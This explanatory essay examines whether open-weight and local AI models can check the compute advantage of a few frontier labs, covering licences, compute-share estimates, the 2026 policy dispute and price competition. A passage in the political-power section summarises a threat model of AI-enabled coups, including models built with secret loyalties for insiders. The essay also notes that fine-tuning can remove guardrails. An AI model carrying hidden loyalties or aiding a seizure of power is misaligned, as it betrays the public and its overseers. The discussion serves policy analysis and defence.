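# Open and local AI as a counterweight to the compute advantage of frontier labs

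## What open models, local models and compute are, and how the dispute arose

An open AI model is one that anyone can download and run. A local model is an open model running on hardware that its user controls, such as a phone, a laptop or an organisation's own server. The usual alternative is to send requests over the internet to a company that owns or rents large data centres, and a few companies have most of those. Advocates of open and local models hope free copies will stop these companies from using their hardware advantage to control prices, access and politics. Others think the most capable models are too dangerous to give away, or that giving them away changes little while the same few companies have most of the hardware.

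### How a developer trains a model, and what it takes to run one

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic on them. The weights set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. Developers find the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. During training, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. Training repeats this process across trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words).

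According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, this first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training, which follows, takes less computing and more human labour. Developers use it to make the raw model useful and to give it guardrails, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

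People in the field call this computing capacity "compute". Chips differ, so analysts often convert a collection of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same capacity. Some developers own their compute and others rent it, often from one of the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

Running the finished model is called inference. The weights no longer change, but generating each token still requires a pass of arithmetic through them. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the total grows with the number of users and the length of the output. Reasoning models produce long outputs because they work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly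 from post-training and from extra compute during inference. A company short of chips is therefore at a disadvantage both in training models and in serving customers.

However, any fixed level of ability is getting cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the price of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, also saves compute. Some researchers have got good results from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, because it needs a stronger model to copy from. The companies that train frontier models are called frontier labs. One common measure of the frontier is the Epoch Capabilities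 Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Outsiders can use a closed model like Anthropic's Claude only through a service that its developer controls, such as a chat application or an API (which lets other software send requests and receive answers). Some developers let customers adjust a closed model through the API, but the weights never leave the developer's machines.

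The developer of an open-weight model puts its weights online. *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists three consequences. First, people can change the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on a language the developer neglected, which takes far less skill and compute than training from scratch. Fine-tuning can also remove guardrails. Second, the developer cannot see what users do with the model and cannot take the weights back, because people who have them can share copies. Third, users can run the model on their own or rented machines without sending the developer any data.

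The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it went beyond the risks of closed models, of other technology such as search engines, and of weights already in circulation. It conceded that this test is awkward because most evidence about a model's risks arrives after its release.

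An open-source model has to meet a higher standard. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It does not require the data itself. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to the tiny niche of systems that developers could train on open data alone.

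The well-known developers don't meet even the milder demand. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the OSI asks for. Some models do come with their weights, data and code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build one such family, OLMo, lists several, most of them tools for research. But the models at the centre of the dispute are open-weight, and much of the public argument does not clearly distinguish "open-weight" from "open source". Meta has long called its Llama models open source, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan treats the two terms as equivalent, as *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) points out.

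For many uses, published weights are enough, because anyone can fine-tune them without the training data or code. The data and code matter to someone who wants to know what went into a model or to build its successor. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) observes that without data or code, the original developer's choices become the defaults for everyone downstream. Even with both, building a successor would still require compute. Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components, including compute, data, code and weights, each of which can be open or closed to a different degree, so publishing the weights opens only one of the eight.

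### Licences

Weights come with a licence that sets out what users may do with them. Permissive licences allow nearly any use, including modification, sale and redistribution, as long as the user keeps the copyright and licence notices. The common ones are MIT, which DeepSeek uses, and Apache 2.0, which covers Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Other developers write their own terms. Lambert sorts the added conditions into three groups:

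- Revenue limits. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from companies that sell inference and pass a threshold of $20 million.
- Branding. Llama 4's licence asks for the words "Built with Llama". Lambert remarks that such rules have mostly not stuck.
- Use restrictions. Llama's licence forbids certain uses, and the terms for the first three generations of Google's Gemma let Google restrict use remotely.

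None of these custom licences counts as open source, and courts have not yet tested many of their terms. Developers also loosen or tighten their terms between versions. Google moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0, while the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but then added a security review for the largest companies with GLM-5.3.

A permissive licence does not make a model open source, because the licence covers only what the developer chose to publish. Half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's data have an OSI-approved licence, but the OSI warns that this does not indicate that they meet its definition of open source AI. Licences are often poorly documented for less widely used models. In the sample used in *Open Source AI Discovery*, a study of the terms on which developers release models, 28% of models had an MIT or Apache 2.0 licence and 58% had a licence listed as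 "unknown".

### Running a model locally

Someone who downloads a model's weights still needs a machine with enough memory to hold them. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, more than an ordinary computer has. Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, reduces that to about 35 gigabytes at four bits per weight, usually with some loss of quality. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, would still need about 200 gigabytes at four bits per weight.

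People who run models locally mostly use smaller or compressed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes this as a partial way around the hardware barrier, because countries and organisations without AI chips can adapt a small model on conventional servers. Some models can run on a phone. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives the example of East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal. Users of the largest open-weight models tend to run them in commercial data centres. The model's developer cannot cut these users off, and they can switch to another data centre operator, but they still depend on one.

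### Two traditions behind the word "open"

Arguments for open models draw on two older movements in software, which agree about nearly every program and disagree about why it matters.

Richard Stallman started the free software campaign in 1983. "Free" refers to liberty, not price, and means that users should be able to run a program for any purpose, study and change it, and share both original and changed copies. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, Stallman argues that if they can't, the program's developer holds a power over them that no one should have. He makes the same objection to doing your computing on someone else's server. With an online translation service, for example, the operator controls the job and sees the user's data. The objection applies to closed AI models and to open-weight models hosted by another company, but not to a copy run locally. Stallman also argues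 that governments have a duty to keep full control of the computing they do for the public.

The phrase "open source" dates from a meeting in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, shortly after the browser company Netscape announced that it would publish its source code. According to the Open Source Initiative's own history (2006), the participants wanted to make the business case for open development under a label without the philosophical and political associations of "free software". They made the practical argument that software gets better when many people can inspect and improve it.

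Supporters of open source and free software respond differently to an excellent proprietary program. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman writes that an open source enthusiast will be surprised and ask for a copy, while a free software activist will turn it down and support a free replacement. Stallman is a partisan, but the distinction applies well to AI. The competition case for open models comes from the open source side and promises better and cheaper products, so it weakens if closed models prove better value. The political case comes from free software and concerns who controls the technology, so a superior closed model does not answer it. It is also stricter about licences. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* rules out any licence that makes some users pay for their freedoms, or that the developer can revoke from a user who has done nothing wrong.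 Revenue limits fail the first test, and the power to restrict use remotely, which Google reserved for early Gemma models, seems hard to reconcile with the second.

### From LLaMA to the dispute of July 2026

Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models begins with LLaMA, and the quarrel over policy grew up alongside the releases on it.

- February 2023: Meta released LLaMA, and within weeks the weights leaked online.
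- December 2023: The French company Mistral AI published Mixtral over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.
- July 2024: Meta released Llama 3.1, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for "open source" AI, by which he meant open weights.
- July 2024: The US government's telecommunications agency, in NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, advised against restricting open weights for the time being.
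- September 2024: California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill with duties that, according to Nobel and colleagues, developers of open-weight frontier models could not have met.
- October 2024: The OSI published its definition of open-source AI, a date that Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) records.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.
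- August 2025: OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019.
- Mid-July 2026: Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, introduced Kimi K3, a rival to the leading American models on key benchmarks according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.
- 20 July 2026: Axios reported that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.
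- 24 July 2026: Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly, as Miller (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*, reported.
- 27 July 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, wrote that his company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

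OpenAI and Google signed the companies' letter a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign it. Amodei's explanation did not persuade Masnick (2026), who wrote in *open weights* that Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants to ban everything that makes them good. According to Krikorian, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

The dispute outlasted the proposal and includes four positions. The competition case is that open models keep prices down and leave customers free to switch providers, while strict safety rules risk regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. The political case is that people need capable models that no single company or government can withdraw, even if a closed service is better or cheaper. Those who argue for restriction would keep the most capable models closed, because anyone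 can remove the guardrails from published weights and nobody can recall the copies. Some critics argue that compute matters more than weights, so free downloads leave power with the firms that can train the next model and run the current one for millions of people.

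## The argument that large compute clusters give a few firms power

Advocates of open models and the critics who think free weights change little share a premise, which is that large computing clusters give a few firms power over everyone else. The argument for it has five steps:

1. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and larger training runs, and so builds better models.
2. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute.
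3. Compute also limits how many copies of a model can work at once.
4. Whoever controls the best models and the hardware to run them decides who may use them and on what terms.
5. Control of that kind turns into political power.

Analysts have measured or carefully estimated the growth in compute, revenue and spending. Labs set the terms of access to their own models today, though how much power this gives them depends on whether customers can go elsewhere. The argument also relies on two forecasts, that the loop between revenue and compute will continue until two or three firms use most of the world's AI chips, and that this will give those firms political power.

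### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Elsewhere it gave the rise as about 60% to about two-thirds, so the increase is more certain than the exact shares. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, equivalent to some 5 million H100s and mostly in TPUs, which it designs itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

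Epoch AI gets these numbers by estimating chip sales from vendors' financial reports, then dividing the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100s, even if its real advantage on a given job is larger or smaller. Epoch credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so a lab that rents all its chips appears to have none.

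OpenAI and Anthropic are very nearly in that position. To see what the labs actually have at their disposal, Epoch made separate estimates of use, covering research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Estimated use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
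| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own |

Of the five labs, only OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are much less certain, because their parent companies also use AI chips to choose what people see in their feeds and search results. About half of Google's AI capacity goes to its cloud division, which rents chips to outside customers but also runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI (2026) acknowledges "some guesswork" in its models, and it is unclear whether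 OpenAI had more computing power than Google DeepMind.

The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but a chip takes weeks or months to install. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38% of them. If it is two quarters, about 12 million were running and the labs used about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five probably used less than half. Other chips likely went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, recommender systems, image generators and work in biology and robotics.

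At the end of 2025, companies other than the frontier labs held most of the world's AI compute. These companies were mainly the labs' suppliers, and the labs competed with one another to rent from them. Some of the suppliers are also the labs' rivals. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which has a competing lab. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

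No complete count for 2026 exists yet, but according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in a single quarter of that year. That is more than OpenAI's whole estimated fleet at the end of 2025. The split between firms that own compute and firms that use it may also be changing. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* that Anthropic's draft share prospectus includes more than $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom, on top of its contracts with cloud companies.

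### From more compute to better models

The computation used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch's database. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, and the models with the seven highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. The ranking is incomplete because about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate.

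Labs use their chips for more than final training runs. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments, and in 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and inference. A lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time. A bigger cluster therefore lets researchers try more ideas at once, as well as train a bigger final model.

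Among the richest labs, though, more compute has not reliably meant a better model. Anthropic was third in Epoch's estimates for 2025, with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. Anthropic had added a great deal of compute in between, so the comparison is rough. Still, Meta and SpaceXAI also had more than half a million H100-equivalents each and did not hold the record. Compute on this scale seems necessary to compete for first place, but it doesn't guarantee it. How much a lab needs if it uses its chips more efficiently is much disputed.

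### From better models to revenue, and back to compute

In *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), You and Bye describe a "compute feedback loop": better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and compute makes better AI. OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. You and Bye suggest that the labs' coding agents passed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, which would be a direct example of better AI bringing in revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

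Frontier labs put revenue back into compute. Anthropic's chips and data centres cost it almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). The quarterly cost was 58% of its revenue for that quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year.

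Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains why this might price out other buyers. In the podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), he puts the base cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and says that Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt. A company that earns several times what its chips cost can outbid one that earns less from the same chips. The hourly rent of AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which fits this explanation, and Epoch thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Anyone who rents chips to run an open-weight model also has to pay the higher price.

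One weak point in the loop is that the labs' costs are much more fixed than their income. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports from the company's filing that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, mostly from customers who pay for what they use, many of whom have no long-term contract. If they moved to a cheaper model, Anthropic would still owe the money for the chips. Rubio-Licht also reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter and attributes it largely to computing costs. But a $10 billion compute bill against $17 billion of revenue cannot by itself produce a loss of that size, so the loss is a poor guide to whether customers cover the cost of the chips.

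Outside money also helps, and some of it comes from the companies that rent compute to the labs. Amazon and Google were early investors in Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), and by Parekh's breakdown Anthropic has committed about $110 billion to each of their cloud businesses. Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop frontier compute from growing in the near term. You and Bye are less sure about revenue. Growth could slow once most of the likely customers for coding agents have them, as OpenAI's did after the first rush to ChatGPT, or each new level of capability could open a new market. The loop has worked for about three years, and whether it works for another three depends on which of these happens.

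### How fast a lab's share of compute can grow

Epoch offers what it calls a naïve illustration. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, near the top of its estimate of 15–20% for the end of 2025. Their compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples. Each year their share is multiplied by 4/3, so after *t* years it is

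20% × (4/3)^*t*

and the time it takes to double is ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. Epoch rounds this to 2.5. After five years the two labs would have about 84% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 80% in Epoch's rounding.

How fast the labs' share of the world's AI compute grows depends on the ratio between their growth rate and the world's, and small changes in either make a big difference. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the quarterly additions to the world's AI capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity settled at that growth rate and the labs kept quadrupling their compute each year, their share would double in a year and a half. If the labs only tripled theirs each year, doubling would take almost four years. If the world's compute tripled each year too, the labs' share would stay at 20%. The latest figures for the labs measure spending, so they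 don't settle how fast the labs' compute is growing. Chips get roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, which makes compute grow faster than spending, but higher rents have the opposite effect.

Once the labs use most of the world's compute, their compute can't grow much faster than the chip industry does. Epoch calculates that sustaining fourfold growth from then on would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the labs' compute will grow more slowly, although they might already dominate the industry by then.

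Patel's forecast is steeper. He says about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic, well above their share of the existing stock, and he expects them to have most of the world's usable compute by 2028. *By 2028, most of the world's AI compute will belong to just two companies*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the calculation. The industry adds 30 gigawatts this year, 50 next year and 70 the year after, and by the end of 2027 the two labs take half of the new capacity. Because new chips do three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation, recent purchases soon provide more compute than all older chips combined.

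This makes it plausible that the labs' share will rise quickly, but other buyers get the new chips too. If two companies start below half of the total and take half of each year's additions, their share approaches half but never passes it. For Patel to be right, the two labs must take well over half of the capacity added in 2028, or get clearly better chips than everyone else. Forecasts of the total have also been wrong before. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year from March 2025 to the end of 2027, but Epoch estimates that it tripled in 2025.

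### From compute to control over access

Every running copy of a model takes up chips, so a lab's supply of chips limits how much work its models can do at once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) summarises Emberson and Sevilla's finding that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In a shortage, a lab has to choose which customers to serve, what price to charge and how much capacity to keep for itself. Patel thinks the labs are already shifting compute from inference to research.

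Few people make these choices. Anthropic's arrangements are unusually well documented because it is selling shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. One class of stock, held mainly by "strategic business partners", has almost no votes, so a partner could own much of the company without being able to outvote anyone. A partner that also supplied the chips would still have leverage through its contracts. Anthropic presents the trust as a check on commercial pressure, but someone worried about concentrated power may see it as another small group that nobody outside elected.

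A lab's control over access gives it power only if the customers it turns away have nowhere else to go. Customers without long-term contracts can currently move their work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic's rise past OpenAI in revenue suggests that the market leader's position is not secure. Competition protects customers less if every supplier is short of chips or if all the labs refuse the same kinds of customer. It would also protect them less in Patel's 2028 scenario, which has two suppliers instead of five.

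### From market power to political power

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several could. A developer pays the huge cost of training once, and serving each additional customer costs little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. They expect strong competition among less capable models. They worry most that a monopoly in models could spread to the products that other companies build on them. They want antitrust authorities to prevent this and regulators to set quality and safety standards for the leading models.

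Three years on, the prediction looks only partly right. Training costs have risen as predicted, but several labs are still in the race and the lead in revenue has changed hands. Serving customers is also no longer a small extra cost. When half of a lab's compute goes to inference, as OpenAI's did in 2025, a large part of its costs grows with each new user. That weakens the case for a natural monopoly. Patel's argument about outbidding is a separate case for concentration, and it depends only on chips staying scarce and the leading labs earning more from them than others can.

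Even a monopoly over AI models would not by itself give a company political power. Governments can still tax, regulate and break up companies, and they can decide who gets compute. When the United States tightened its export controls in 2025, official Nvidia exports to China paused. The argument that market power leads to political power is incomplete without a reason why governments would lose this advantage over companies.

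*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could make it easier to seize a state or stay in office unlawfully. Anyone who wants to do this has always needed the cooperation of many other people, such as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. The paper describes three ways this might happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally. Insiders at a developer could build secret loyalties into models that a government or army later adopts. A small group could also have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

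Compute matters most for the danger that one group will have sole access to a powerful model. A lab with a large cluster could run many copies of a model it had not released, and outsiders would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. But this danger depends on AI being able to replace most of the people a coup now requires, and on one group being well ahead of all the others. Neither condition has been met, so the evidence is limited to reasoning about incentives and capabilities and to past coups, which took place without AI.

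*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends firm rules against models helping anyone seize power, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to powerful systems so that no one group has sole access. Closed labs could do all of this without publishing weights, if they were willing to or if a government made them. Publishing weights would give more people access without their needing permission, but it would counter this danger only if the published models were close to the best private ones and the people who downloaded them had enough hardware to run them on a comparable scale.

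## The competition case for open models

A lab with far more compute than its rivals could overcharge its customers long before it threatened any government. The competition case for open models is about this power to overcharge. Only a closed model's developer, or a partner the developer approves, can sell access to it. Once a developer publishes the weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model, so the price should fall towards the cost of running it. Customers can switch hosts and keep the same model, and new companies can build products on it without paying to train their own.

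### The letter of July 2026

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, brought the case to a wide audience. It came a week after Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 (Shepard, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, 2026), but it mentions neither Moonshot nor China. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft shepherded the letter and 235 companies had signed it by 2 August. Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories.

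Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that startups, universities and public institutions can build on open models without training their own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". An organisation could keep the most expensive models for its hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. They also expect open weights to create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers, as well as among the companies that train models. They say customers would have more control, because a business that can adapt a model and run it wherever it likes can change providers without losing what it has built.

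They ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models. Amodei disputes the letter's claims about security.

Some supporters defend open models as competition for the leading closed labs. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, wrote that these labs were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and that they wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Michele Catasta, president of Replit, which sells services built on other companies' models, told Forlini (2026) in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay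 available* that Chinese models could put some pressure on prices and that everyone in the business would welcome it.

### How an open model limits the price of a closed one

An example with invented numbers shows how this pressure works. A buyer values a task at $10 when a closed model does it and at $8 when an open model does it a little worse. The open model costs $1 to run, and competition among hosts has brought its price down to that. By using the open model, the buyer gains 8 − 1 = $7. The buyer will choose the closed model only if it leaves a gain at least as large, so the closed seller can charge at most 10 − 7 = $3. In general:

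highest price of the closed model = (value of closed − value of open) + price of open

Without the open model, the seller could charge up to $10. The buyer saves as much as $7 without using the open model, so open models can hold prices down even when few people choose them.

The highest price for the closed model depends on how good the open model is. If the open model improves until the buyer values its work at $9.50, that price drops to $1.50. If the open model cannot do the task at all, only the buyer's budget or a rival closed lab limits the price. So open models may make routine work cheap without affecting the price of the hardest work.

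Switching costs and higher chip rents also raise the most a closed seller can charge. If switching to the open model would cost the buyer $2 per task in rewritten software and staff time, the seller can charge $5 instead of $3. If frontier labs bid up chip rents until the open model costs $2 to run, the seller can charge $4 instead of $3.

### Competition among hosts

The best evidence on hosts comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach models from many companies through one connection. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected its daily prices and usage from May to September 2025. Sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3, an open model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was available from five sources, but all five charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic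 set it.

Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens that summer, and open models cost $0.23. Nagle and Yue attribute most of this gap to competition among hosts. Their data fit that explanation but don't prove it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Nagle and Yue also had no figures for what closed models cost to run, so higher running costs could explain some of the gap.

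Licences can limit how far competition lowers prices. If a developer charges large hosts for the separate agreement that licences like Kimi K3's require, competition can bring the price down only to the cost of running the model plus the fee.

Developers of open models can also raise prices. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list price for output tokens between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold, which Mozilla records as the first price rise for an open model. DeepSeek's customers could look for another host for the same model, whereas customers of a closed model would have had to pay the higher price or change models. The new host would still need to rent chips cheaply enough to charge less than DeepSeek.

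### How much of the fall in prices is due to competition

AI has become much cheaper, and advocates of open models tend to credit those models. Carey writes in *Mozilla Report* that a model at the level of GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens three years ago and now costs $0.40, a 50-fold drop that Mozilla attributes largely to open-weight releases. But prices also fall when engineers find ways to get the same answer with less computation, whether or not anyone publishes weights.

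Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They combined prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. This gave them the cost of running each test, which is a better measure than the price per token because reasoning models use many more tokens. Among the models that offered the best score for the money, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

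Gundlach and colleagues then looked at open-weight models alone. Anyone can host these, so their prices should already be close to cost, and any further fall should come mostly from better technology. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms cut prices about threefold a year.

Over three years, that rate produces a 27-fold fall. Chips that get 30% more cost-effective each year add another factor of about 2.2, bringing the total to almost 60-fold. Technical progress could therefore account for all of Mozilla's 50-fold drop. The comparison is rough, because the price of the strongest models fell 31-fold a year and that of the weakest only 1.7-fold. Still, these figures don't show that open releases caused most of the fall.

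The study offers weak evidence that competition matters. Prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open ones. Among models that scored between 40% and 60% on the science test, closed models suddenly became much cheaper while open ones did not. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition was the reason, but concede that their trend line fits this group badly. The competition could also have come from other closed labs.

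There is better evidence that buyers save money by switching to open models. The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's annual study, OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and another 33% to caching, which lowers the price of reusing text a model has already processed.

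### Open models' share of work and of money

In July 2026 Mozilla said that open models powered "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" but captured 4% of the revenue. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) called this gap "the prize" that companies are fighting over.

The one-third and 4% figures probably describe different periods. The 4% matches what Nagle and Yue found on OpenRouter in the summer of 2025, when open models handled 21% of the tokens. The Open Source Initiative cites the same Mozilla report but gives 20% and 4%. Mozilla's analysis also relied on OpenRouter's data, so "real-world AI usage" is too broad a description.

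The numbers were out of date by the end of the year. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and shows open models' share rising from under a third to more than three-quarters within twelve months. Kitson reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) that open models first handled most of the tokens on Vercel's similar service for software developers in August 2026.

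| Source | Platform and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter | OpenRouter, week of 1 December 2025 | 31% | – |
| Kitson | Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | – |
| OpenRouter | OpenRouter, week of 23 November 2026 | 78% | A little over 25% |

Open models' share of spending on OpenRouter grew about sixfold in little more than a year, more than their share of tokens did. Closed models still received almost three-quarters of the spending. These shares imply that customers paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

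Token counts exaggerate how much work open models do. An AI agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step, so the average agent request on OpenRouter in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. In November, agents accounted for 79% of the tokens but only 21% of the requests. A cheap model that is popular for running agents can therefore rank first by tokens without doing most of the work. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 78 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December, eight times as many as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but that does not mean it did eight times as much useful work.

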